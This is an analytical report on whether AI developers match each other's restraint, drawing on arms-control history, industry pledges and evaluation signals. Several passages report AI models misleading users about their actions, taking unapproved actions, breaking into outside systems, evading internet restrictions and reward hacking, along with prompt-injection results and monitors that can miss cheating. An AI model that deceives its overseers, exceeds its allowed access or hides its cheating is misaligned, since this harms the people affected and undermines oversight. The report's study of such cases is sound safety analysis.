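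Bush's 1991 initiative fits GRIT only in part. He acted first and invited a reply, but his steps were large and came after years of treaties and summits had reduced tension. Statistical evidence from this period isn't encouraging for GRIT either. Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff found that US-Soviet relations improved largely because Gorbachev came to power, and that hostile behaviour overrode the effect of Soviet GRIT measures.

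GRIT can build trust only if the initiator can tell a real response from a false one, and the biological weapons ban shows that Osgood's rules don't solve this problem. The Soviet Union appeared to reciprocate by signing the convention, and an observer counting cooperative steps would have scored that as a success. GRIT also assumes that the rival is willing and able to follow, as Horowitz objected in the 1960s in *Unilateral Initiatives*. Gorbachev was willing to cut many weapons, but he didn't close the biological programme even when foreign leaders confronted him with it.

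Small successes may also be weak evidence that restraint will hold when the stakes are higher. In an earlier article on GRIT, Bidgood cites the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's point that the temptation to cheat grows with the stakes. Osgood seems to have recognised this danger, since his later version of the strategy put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side defects.

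Advice about the first step conflicts. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* presents reversibility as an advantage of GRIT, because a country can undo its steps without seriously weakening its security. Bidgood and Revill recommend steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, because a rival will doubt the sincerity of anything less. A country can follow both pieces of advice if it gives up something visible that it doesn't need for protection. Bush did this by ordering the destruction of thousands of warheads while keeping a large deterrent. Bidgood and Revill also advise telling the rival privately first, as Kennedy's staff did, and acting when both sides are at a similar stage of weapons development. They warn that their three cases, all American or Soviet, are too few to establish general rules.

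In the table, the 1963 treaty has its own row because it corrected the main faults of the moratorium before it.

| Case | Plan | Assumption about the Soviets | What outsiders could observe | How long a breach could stay hidden | American hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–1961 | Stop all tests during talks on a ban | They won't resume, or the United States will have time to respond | Tests in the atmosphere, but few preparations and not small underground tests | Days for a test in the atmosphere; possibly years for small underground tests | Weak, because the country dismantled most of its test infrastructure |
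| Test ban treaty, from 1963 | Stop all tests except those underground | They won't test in the atmosphere, under water or in space | Nearly all of the banned tests | Days in most cases | Continued underground tests and a duty to stay ready for others, though readiness declined |
| Biological weapons ban, from 1972 | Destroy the weapons and sign a convention without inspections | They will give up weapons that they could make in secret | Very little before the 1979 outbreak and the 1989 defection | More than 14 years | Nuclear weapons |
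| Short-range nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Withdraw most of the weapons and invite a reply | They want to bring their weapons home and can do so | Some withdrawals, but not the number of warheads in storage | Decades | A small force in Europe and the long-range arsenal |

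## How AI developers' expectations of one another have turned out

AI developers have been forecasting each other's behaviour since at least 2019, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. The record is short, and much of it is statements rather than actions. A chief executive can endorse a slower pace without giving anything up. Withholding a finished model means losing sales, so it is better evidence that a company is committed to restraint. Neither shows that rivals will follow, which can be judged only from their later conduct.

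### Four cases before 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories. The company published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the full one for spam and disinformation. In the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers had the skill to reproduce and publish the model, but it expected that few organisations could do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss the dangers.

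On 20 August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. Two other research teams had adopted staged releases. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a full-size copy, which they said cost about $50,000 in computing. They argued that others could easily do the same and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

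OpenAI's forecast about GPT-2 held for six months. Most of the groups that could have published the model chose not to, but two people did. A plan that needs everyone to hold back therefore depends on the least cautious group able to act. The case is weaker evidence about companies today, because GPT-2 was a research model and nobody was losing customers by withholding it.

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022 but held it back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the company feared starting an arms race, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Amodei thinks the delay probably gained the world a few months and says it clearly hurt Anthropic's business.

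Anthropic held Claude back because it expected a popular chatbot to start a race. It seems to have been right, since Google announced its own chatbot within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. But holding Claude back could delay the race only until another developer released a chatbot, and rivals couldn't reciprocate because Anthropic didn't announce its restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that the delay was a few months, but nobody can check how rivals would have responded to an earlier release of Claude.

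Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect its rivals. It was worried about what the model's system card, a safety document published with it, calls "acceleration risk", the danger that a race would lower safety standards and bring powerful AI sooner. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce this risk. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and released the model without the extra delay. Anthropic released Claude on the same day, and Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public a week later.

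Those launches weren't responses to GPT-4, because both companies had been preparing them for some time. OpenAI published the direction of the forecasts but not their size, so outsiders can't score their accuracy. The exercise is still a useful model for other companies, because OpenAI asked how its own release would change what rivals did. OpenAI then released GPT-4 even though the forecasts supported waiting, so even a good forecast may not change a decision.

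The last early case is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it couldn't keep below the limits in that framework.

By March 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had published such a policy, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft. The company promised a final version within three months but took about six. METR's list did not include some of the signatories, such as Mistral in France and Zhipu in China.

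A company that expected every signatory to meet the deadline would have been wrong about eight of the 20, but right about nearly all of its closest American competitors. Publishing a policy is much easier than stopping work when the policy requires it, though, and Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise to stop, as described earlier.

### The calls for a slower pace

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar accidents at several companies in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Nine days later Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August, and Google three in September.

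These incidents make the rest of the year harder to interpret. If two companies slow down after the same scare, each may be responding to the scare rather than to the other company. Someone who saw only the slowdowns might conclude that one company's restraint had led to the other's.

On 28 July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

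The employees wanted to prepare for coordination but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. This let people sign who disagreed about whether it was time to do so, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The companies' replies were just as careful and committed them to nothing. According to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and Anthropic said that its research pointed to the need for suitable tools.

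Pachocki went further on 6 September in his essay *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. He also said OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", according to the Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’*.

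Pachocki forecast that rivals would show restraint and also made a unilateral commitment. Both were too vague to test, because he didn't say how many slowdowns he expected or by when, or what would make OpenAI withhold scaling. Three days earlier, OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time.

Later that month Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown a swarm of AI agents pursuing a goal nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

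Amodei's plan had three steps, which made different assumptions about rivals. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators whatever others did, and Amodei asked governments to make other developers do the same. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Only the first step bound Anthropic immediately, and it doesn't slow development by itself. The other two would, but they required others to act.

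Rivals responded quickly. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI's Sam Altman, xAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all supported the proposal. Altman also committed OpenAI to admitting independent evaluators, which is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer matching another's step.

Amodei believes that when one company adopts a responsible practice, competition for staff pushes others to copy it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

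He has an interest in believing this, and his evidence is anecdotal. Mowshowitz adds that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice matters to them, which would mislead the other companies. The promise to admit evaluators may also have had other causes, since OpenAI had just had the year's most notorious accident and needed to reassure the public.

The matching step was also smaller than it sounded. According to Mowshowitz, neither company has given its evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Even full access would have been a much smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than a delay. OpenAI's promise is therefore evidence that rivals will copy a visible measure that requires fairly little sacrifice, but not that they will give up months of progress.

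### Why the companies can't simply agree

Antitrust law partly explains why companies make public statements about restraint instead of signing contracts. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Two companies that agree to delay their products are restricting what customers can buy, which antitrust law typically aims to prevent. Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support.

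A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is dangerous.

Antitrust law allows a company to slow down on its own, even if it hopes that others will follow, but offering to slow down only if a competitor does is legally riskier. In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, told investors that the company would stop competing so hard on price if its only rival did the same. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted. A public promise to delay a model for as long as a competitor does could be treated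 similarly, though a regulator might be more lenient about a safety measure than a price rise.

However, competitors are allowed to lobby together for a law, and the Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular arrangement. This helps explain why developers keep asking the government to act. The absence of an agreement is weak evidence about what developers want, because companies that would all prefer a joint delay might behave just like companies using antitrust law as an excuse.

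### What the White House Accord leaves out

On 29 September President Trump gathered technology executives to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the closest the industry came to a joint commitment in 2026. The signatories promised internal checks, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

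The accord is one page long and has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass an outside evaluation even if one faced much harder tests. This limits what competitors can learn about each other from the accord. Anthropic's policy, for example, obliges it to match its competitors only if there is strong evidence that every competitor at its level has contained the risk. An evaluator's approval would not provide that evidence unless Anthropic knew what the evaluator had tested.

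The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may fill this gap. But the accord covers only some of the companies that matter. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. No Chinese developer signed either.

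Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. If the government regards the problem as solved, the accord could make a law less likely. A plan that counts on a future law to restrain rivals should allow for that.

### What the companies held back

In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of GPT-6 Astra that it had planned to release in October. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. The model also carried on with tasks without asking and used outside tools when that could be risky.

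When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a finished product that was better than the one it was selling. But the loss was limited, because OpenAI hoped to reuse the underlying model and had released another successor, GPT-6.2, by late November. Its customers waited about a month longer than planned for an improved model. OpenAI had also launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

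Digital Trends reports that OpenAI had also halted training of its most powerful models that month, after an agent got around its internet restrictions and consulted a public chatbot. The halt and the cancellation both came after OpenAI found problems in its own models. They show that the company will sometimes accept a delay to fix a known fault, but not that it would delay a sound model because a rival had delayed one.

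OpenAI's decision didn't give rivals a strong reason to hold back, either. In the example of Alder and Birch, both companies' models had the same weakness, so one company's delay was an obvious reason to question the other's model. Rivals' models may not have shared GPT-6.1 Astra's faults. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic kept releasing models during the autumn, including updates to its leading models, Mythos and Fable. That doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic took advantage of OpenAI's restraint.

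Anthropic's training delay, which Amodei announced in late November, is different because no accident prompted it. It runs until January, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as saying Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. The delay's length therefore depends on Anthropic's own work, not on what rivals do.

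According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began replacing software from outside suppliers with its own.

How much Anthropic gave up is hard to measure. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. At that rate, six weeks of work produces about as much progress as 12 weeks did the year before. But Anthropic lost less than six weeks of progress overall, because only the training of its next model stopped and it could still improve and sell its existing models.

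In his September essay, Amodei aimed for an extra year or two, which he thought would greatly reduce the risk. The six-week delay is between 6% and 12% of that. It is also shorter than the few months that, by his account, usually separate the leading American companies, so Anthropic could probably have stayed near the front even if no rival slowed down. The delay is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expects others to join in, because a company that expected them to race could have chosen a similar delay.

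By contrast, the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to help build others repeats with each new model. If the company trained four such models a year, the waits would add up to eight weeks. The real loss would again be smaller, since researchers can keep using the older model during each wait. Rivals can't observe this wait directly, so they have to rely on Anthropic or its evaluators to confirm it.

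### A limit that depends on rivals' agreement

On 22 November, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that developers across the industry agree on common limits and not cross them until they had reached specific safety milestones. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Altman backed the idea. Pachocki also suggested a way to measure compliance.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI reports its logarithm, and lower scores are better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and a score of 0.76 means 2.1 options. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a sample of OpenAI's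 own code, and models began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics at about 0.76.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026), Pachocki expects new capabilities when scores reach 0.68 to 0.70 and thinks AI could bring a cascade of advances in training as early as 2027. But he didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should begin. Without those details, a rival can't tell what it would give up by agreeing.

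The measure also misses a lot of progress. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Developers also train and test on different data and divide text into different units, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

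In making the proposal, OpenAI published figures that developers usually keep secret, and Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. That sacrifice makes the proposal better evidence of good faith than a simple endorsement, but it is much smaller than accepting a limit alone would be. Infobae found no signed agreement and no public reply from other developers by the next day, which was too soon to expect either.

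### Do the calls serve the companies that make them?

Critics suspect that leading developers want regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect them from competition. Fortune (2026) reports that in August, before Amodei's essays, Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Alberto mentions another suspicion, that the September essay was a marketing ploy before Anthropic sold shares to the public. He also observes that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, so a slowdown might preserve their lead.

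Amodei responded to the August criticism by saying that it depends on what the regulation consists of, and that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. His answer is persuasive for some of his proposals but less so for others. A limit on how fast the most capable models may improve restricts the leaders first and gives companies behind them time to catch up. Mandatory testing has fixed costs that a large company can bear more easily than a small one, unless the rules exempt small developers. Chip controls restrict Chinese competitors and cost Anthropic little.

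Anthropic's delay fits the critics' theory poorly, since it slowed only Anthropic. It might still have helped the company's reputation with customers, staff or regulators. Endorsements by Musk and Hassabis are also ambiguous, because someone whose company is behind has an obvious reason to want the leaders to slow down.

A selfish motive can make a rival's restraint more likely, because a company that would profit from a joint slowdown has a reason to join one and keep to it. The greater danger is a company that benefits from calling for limits but expects them never to take effect. The two companies' statements would look the same, so a forecaster could tell them apart only once the government or their competitors accepted the offer.

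### What so few cases can show

The table lists the cases in order. It leaves out the employees' letter and the accord because neither committed a company to slowing down.

| Date | What the developer expected of rivals | What it did | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, OpenAI | Few could copy GPT-2 at first | Released it in stages over nine months | At least five groups replicated it, and two researchers published a full-size copy after six months |
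| 2022, Anthropic | Releasing Claude would start a race | Held Claude back | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| 2023, OpenAI | A further six-month wait would reduce acceleration | Released GPT-4 without that wait | Anthropic and Google launched chatbots within about a week, after preparing them for some time |
| 2024–2025, Seoul signatories | All would publish safety frameworks by the deadline | 20 companies made the promise | 12 had published one by March 2025, including one draft |
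| September 2026, Anthropic | Governments might have to make others admit evaluators | Promised to admit them regardless | OpenAI made a similar promise |
| September 2026, OpenAI | Voluntary slowdowns would become common | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic continued to release models |
| November 2026, OpenAI | Others might accept a common limit | Published internal measurements | No public reply by the next day |
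| November 2026, Anthropic | American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart | Delayed training by at least six weeks | Too early to tell |

Only three of these cases come close to testing whether rivals match restraint they can see: the staged release of GPT-2, the promise to admit evaluators and the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra. If a reviewer counts the evaluator promise as a success and the other two as failures, a standard calculation gives a 90% range of 10% to 75% for the probability of a match. The calculation starts by treating every value of that probability as equally likely. If GPT-2 also counts as a success, because at least five groups held back for months, the range becomes 25% to 90%.

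Both ranges include Alder's break-even belief of 50%, so Alder can't use the record to decide whether to wait. The ranges are also too narrow, because the calculation treats the cases as independent and alike, even though withholding a research model in 2019 had little in common with admitting inspectors in 2026.

The sample is also biased. Outsiders learn about restraint mainly when a company chooses to announce it. Few people knew about Anthropic's decision in 2022, so it affected nobody's forecast at the time. Outsiders are even less likely to learn of secret racing, because a company that quietly sped up after a rival's delay would look, for a while, as if it had done nothing.

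The evidence so far suggests that developers have copied easy, visible safety measures more readily than demanding ones, and have sometimes delayed models with known faults. No leading developer is yet known to have given up months of progress because a competitor did so first. That may be because few developers have made such a sacrifice for their rivals to follow.

Anthropic's delay is such a chance, but Anthropic had announced it less than two weeks before 5 December. OpenAI halted training and cancelled a release two months earlier, so it can't have been responding to Anthropic's announcement. A rival that reciprocates may postpone a training run it never announced. Outsiders would then see no change until a model failed to appear months later, and they would have to guess whether the cause was restraint, a technical problem or a shortage of chips.

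## Choosing signals that show whether a rival is holding back

Suppose Birch announces that it will delay its next model, and three months later it has released nothing. Alder's managers can't tell from this whether Birch kept its word, because Birch could have finished a stronger model in the first month and used it to build the next one.

Alder's managers need a signal, an observable fact that is either more or less likely if Birch is holding back than if it isn't. The right signal depends on the kind of restraint their plan requires. They can look at what Birch sells to check whether it is keeping an unprotected model off the market, but Birch's product list is nearly useless for judging whether it has stopped developing stronger models.

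### Four tests of a signal

A good signal looks different when a rival is holding back than when it is racing. Suppose Birch needs at least four months between models even at full speed. If it released one in March, Alder will see no new model by June in either case, so the lack of a release isn't evidence of restraint.

The signal also has to arrive in time. The defector who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme was an excellent source, but he came forward more than 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. The leading American AI developers are a few months apart, so a company waiting for a rival needs evidence within weeks.

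A signal of restraint should be one that a racing company would have to give up something valuable to fake. For example, a company that cancels a finished product loses sales whatever its motive, while a chief executive can praise caution in an interview without giving up anything.

Finally, someone outside the company should be able to check the signal. The 1963 test ban, for example, mostly covered explosions that the other side could detect from afar. The checker could be a competitor, or an inspector who keeps the company's secrets and whom competitors trust.

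Few signals pass all four tests, but a company can combine signals that pass different ones. A rival's promise to pause comes early but is easy to fake, so the company can later compare it with an inspector's report, which is hard to fake. If the promise names a date and a specific action, the inspector has something definite to check.

The table rates the main signals for a plan that needs a rival to slow development, not just releases. The ratings are judgements as of December 2026.

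| Signal | Differs between restraint and racing? | Arrives in time? | Costly to fake? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Slightly | Yes | No | Only if they name a date or an action |
| Release dates | Slightly | Late, since development comes first | Silence costs little if the company can use the model internally | Yes |
| System cards and risk reports | Somewhat, if they cover internal models | At release or every few months | Somewhat | In part, because companies redact them |
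| Outside safety tests | Slightly, since they measure care more than speed | Soon after a release | Somewhat | Yes, for public models |
| Incident reports | Slightly | Weeks or months later | No, because a company can leave incidents out | Rarely |
| Legally required disclosures | Somewhat | On the law's schedule | Yes, if the penalties are serious | Regulators can, rivals often can't |
| Staff departures | Slightly | Sometimes | Yes | The departure, but seldom the reason |
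| Embedded evaluators | Strongly, if they examine pace | During development, though reports come later | Yes, if access is wide | Through the evaluators |
| Chip purchases | Slightly | Months ahead | Yes | In part |
| Data centres and power, seen from satellites | Slightly | A year or more ahead | Yes | Size yes, use no |
| On-site inspection (proposed) | Strongly | Depends on how often inspectors visit | Yes | Yes |
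| Hardware-based verification (proposed) | Strongly | Almost at once | Yes, if the devices resist tampering | Yes |

### What companies announce and publish

In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American developers, seemed to swap roles. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyberattack abilities, while Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Someone comparing these statements would have judged OpenAI the more restrained company. But on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly and at first limit only its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. It introduced the model two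 days later.

OpenAI delayed Astra, but a rival that took the August statement as a lasting change of pace would have been wrong within weeks. The release date is also harder to interpret because the release was staggered. A plan that depends on a rival not releasing a dangerous capability should specify whether giving a few trusted testers access counts as a release.

Risk reports can reveal models that don't show up in a company's release dates. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, called only Model 2, that it had no plan to release. But companies decide most of what goes into these reports. Mowshowitz, discussing Amodei's November essay, writes that reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google have revealed embarrassing and alarming facts, but that he can't think of reporting rules that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He also notes that Anthropic wrote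 a compliance framework for California's SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A reviewer who relies on a rival's legal filing should therefore check whether the rival's managers follow that document or a different one.

Outside review makes a risk report more credible, but it takes time. Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August. METR published its reviews of two sections on 20 October and 5 November, 67 and 83 days later, according to its list of publications. A rival that waited for the second review before deciding whether to keep holding back could have lost most of its lead.

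Companies have more to lose from a false statement when the law requires accuracy. Anthropic's statement to investors that it had met its threshold for automated research deserves more weight than the same claim in an interview, because misled investors can sue. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. These reports could help a regulator judge whether a company is being careful, but they don't help its competitors do so, because the state keeps individual reports confidential.

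Public incident counts are hard to compare. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, counts 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases from several developers and includes only those in which an AI agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the others involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. Those counts can't show which model was more prone to such actions unless we also know how many tests each one took.

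A company that looks harder for incidents will also find more of them. Anthropic learned of Claude's three break-ins only because it went back through its test records. How a rival responds to an incident is therefore better evidence of restraint than how many incidents it has found, because a company that stops a training run or withdraws a model gives something up.

Staff who resign in protest also give something up, which makes their warnings more credible than a press release. But people leave for many reasons. In February 2026, some experts left AI companies in protest, while one Anthropic researcher left partly to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Several resignations from one safety team, all for the same stated reason, would be much stronger evidence than one. If nobody resigns, that is weak evidence of restraint, particularly at a company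 preparing to go public, because employees who own shares have a good reason to stay.

### What outside safety tests measure

Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December. The tracker compares AI models on 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. The table shows some of the first results, from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

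| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking in 25 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan says the cheating rate to aim for is very close to zero because agents get chances to cheat many times a day, according to TechRadar's *'A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems'*. With 100 chances a day, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would cheat about once, Claude Fable 5.2 about four times and Grok 4.7 about 51 times.

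The ranking changes with the danger tested. Attacks that hide malicious instructions in the material a model reads succeeded only 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, two other Google models, compared with 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against a model from Nvidia. So a company can't sensibly call a rival "safe" or "unsafe" based on one benchmark, and it should choose the benchmark closest to the danger in its own plan.

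Gray Swan has commercial ties to the industry. It runs private evaluations for AI developers and built 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. It says it funds its public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published conflict-of-interest policy. Nvidia's poor result suggests that the partnership didn't bias the score in Nvidia's favor, at least on that test.

Public tests of a rival's models are very useful evidence for some plans. OpenAI, for example, may loosen its safeguards only after confirming that a rival's system lacks comparable ones, and public tests can help it check this for models on sale. The tests are much less useful for finding out whether a rival has slowed down, because a company can train its models carefully and still race. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of all, and OpenAI released it less than three months after GPT-6 Astra.

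A low misconduct score can also mean that the tester missed some misconduct. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used a language model to search records of other models' tests for cheating. Because this monitor may miss cases, the institute treats the results as lower bounds on cheating. A model that hides its cheating better could therefore appear more honest.

Outside testers usually see only released models. Even when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in summer 2025, each had access only to models the other had already released, according to OpenAI.

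### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its release. By then, its developer might have been using it internally for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also don't show how well a company monitors the models its own staff use.

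Embedded evaluators are meant to fill this gap. Amodei and Altman promised in September to give them employee-like access. Amodei wanted them to check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment on pace and compared it to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks.

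Anthropic has gone further towards keeping the promise. By mid-October, six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover.

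Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. A reviewer who reads that a rival "has outside evaluators" should therefore ask which tier they are in.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November for a programme that its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes as a pilot. Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert human control during training, tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns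 from rewards for its answers. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

This is much less than an employee can see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale, who says none of the four can read the company's internal messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but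 concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise.

By early December OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public. Apollo's Alex Meinke said that OpenAI hadn't given the access it promised and had narrowed the audit to part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). OpenAI's Mark Chen said that Meinke had misrepresented the plan, that the evaluators had the company's largest training run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report no conclusion.

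OpenAI can redact confidential information from Apollo's final report, but Apollo kept the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. That right is valuable to a rival because a report of no problems means little unless readers know where the evaluators could look.

Evaluators can also cover several companies in one report. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tested the best internal models of four developers. Under their agreements with METR, the developers had no right to approve the industry-wide report, but they controlled which of their secrets it disclosed. Such a report is more useful to a rival than four separate ones because the same people apply the same standards to each company.

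However, most of these evaluators examine whether models behave well, not whether companies are slowing down. Even if Apollo answered all its questions, Alder's managers wouldn't learn whether OpenAI had paused anything. METR's reviews of automated research at Anthropic come closest, since they deal with the speed of progress.

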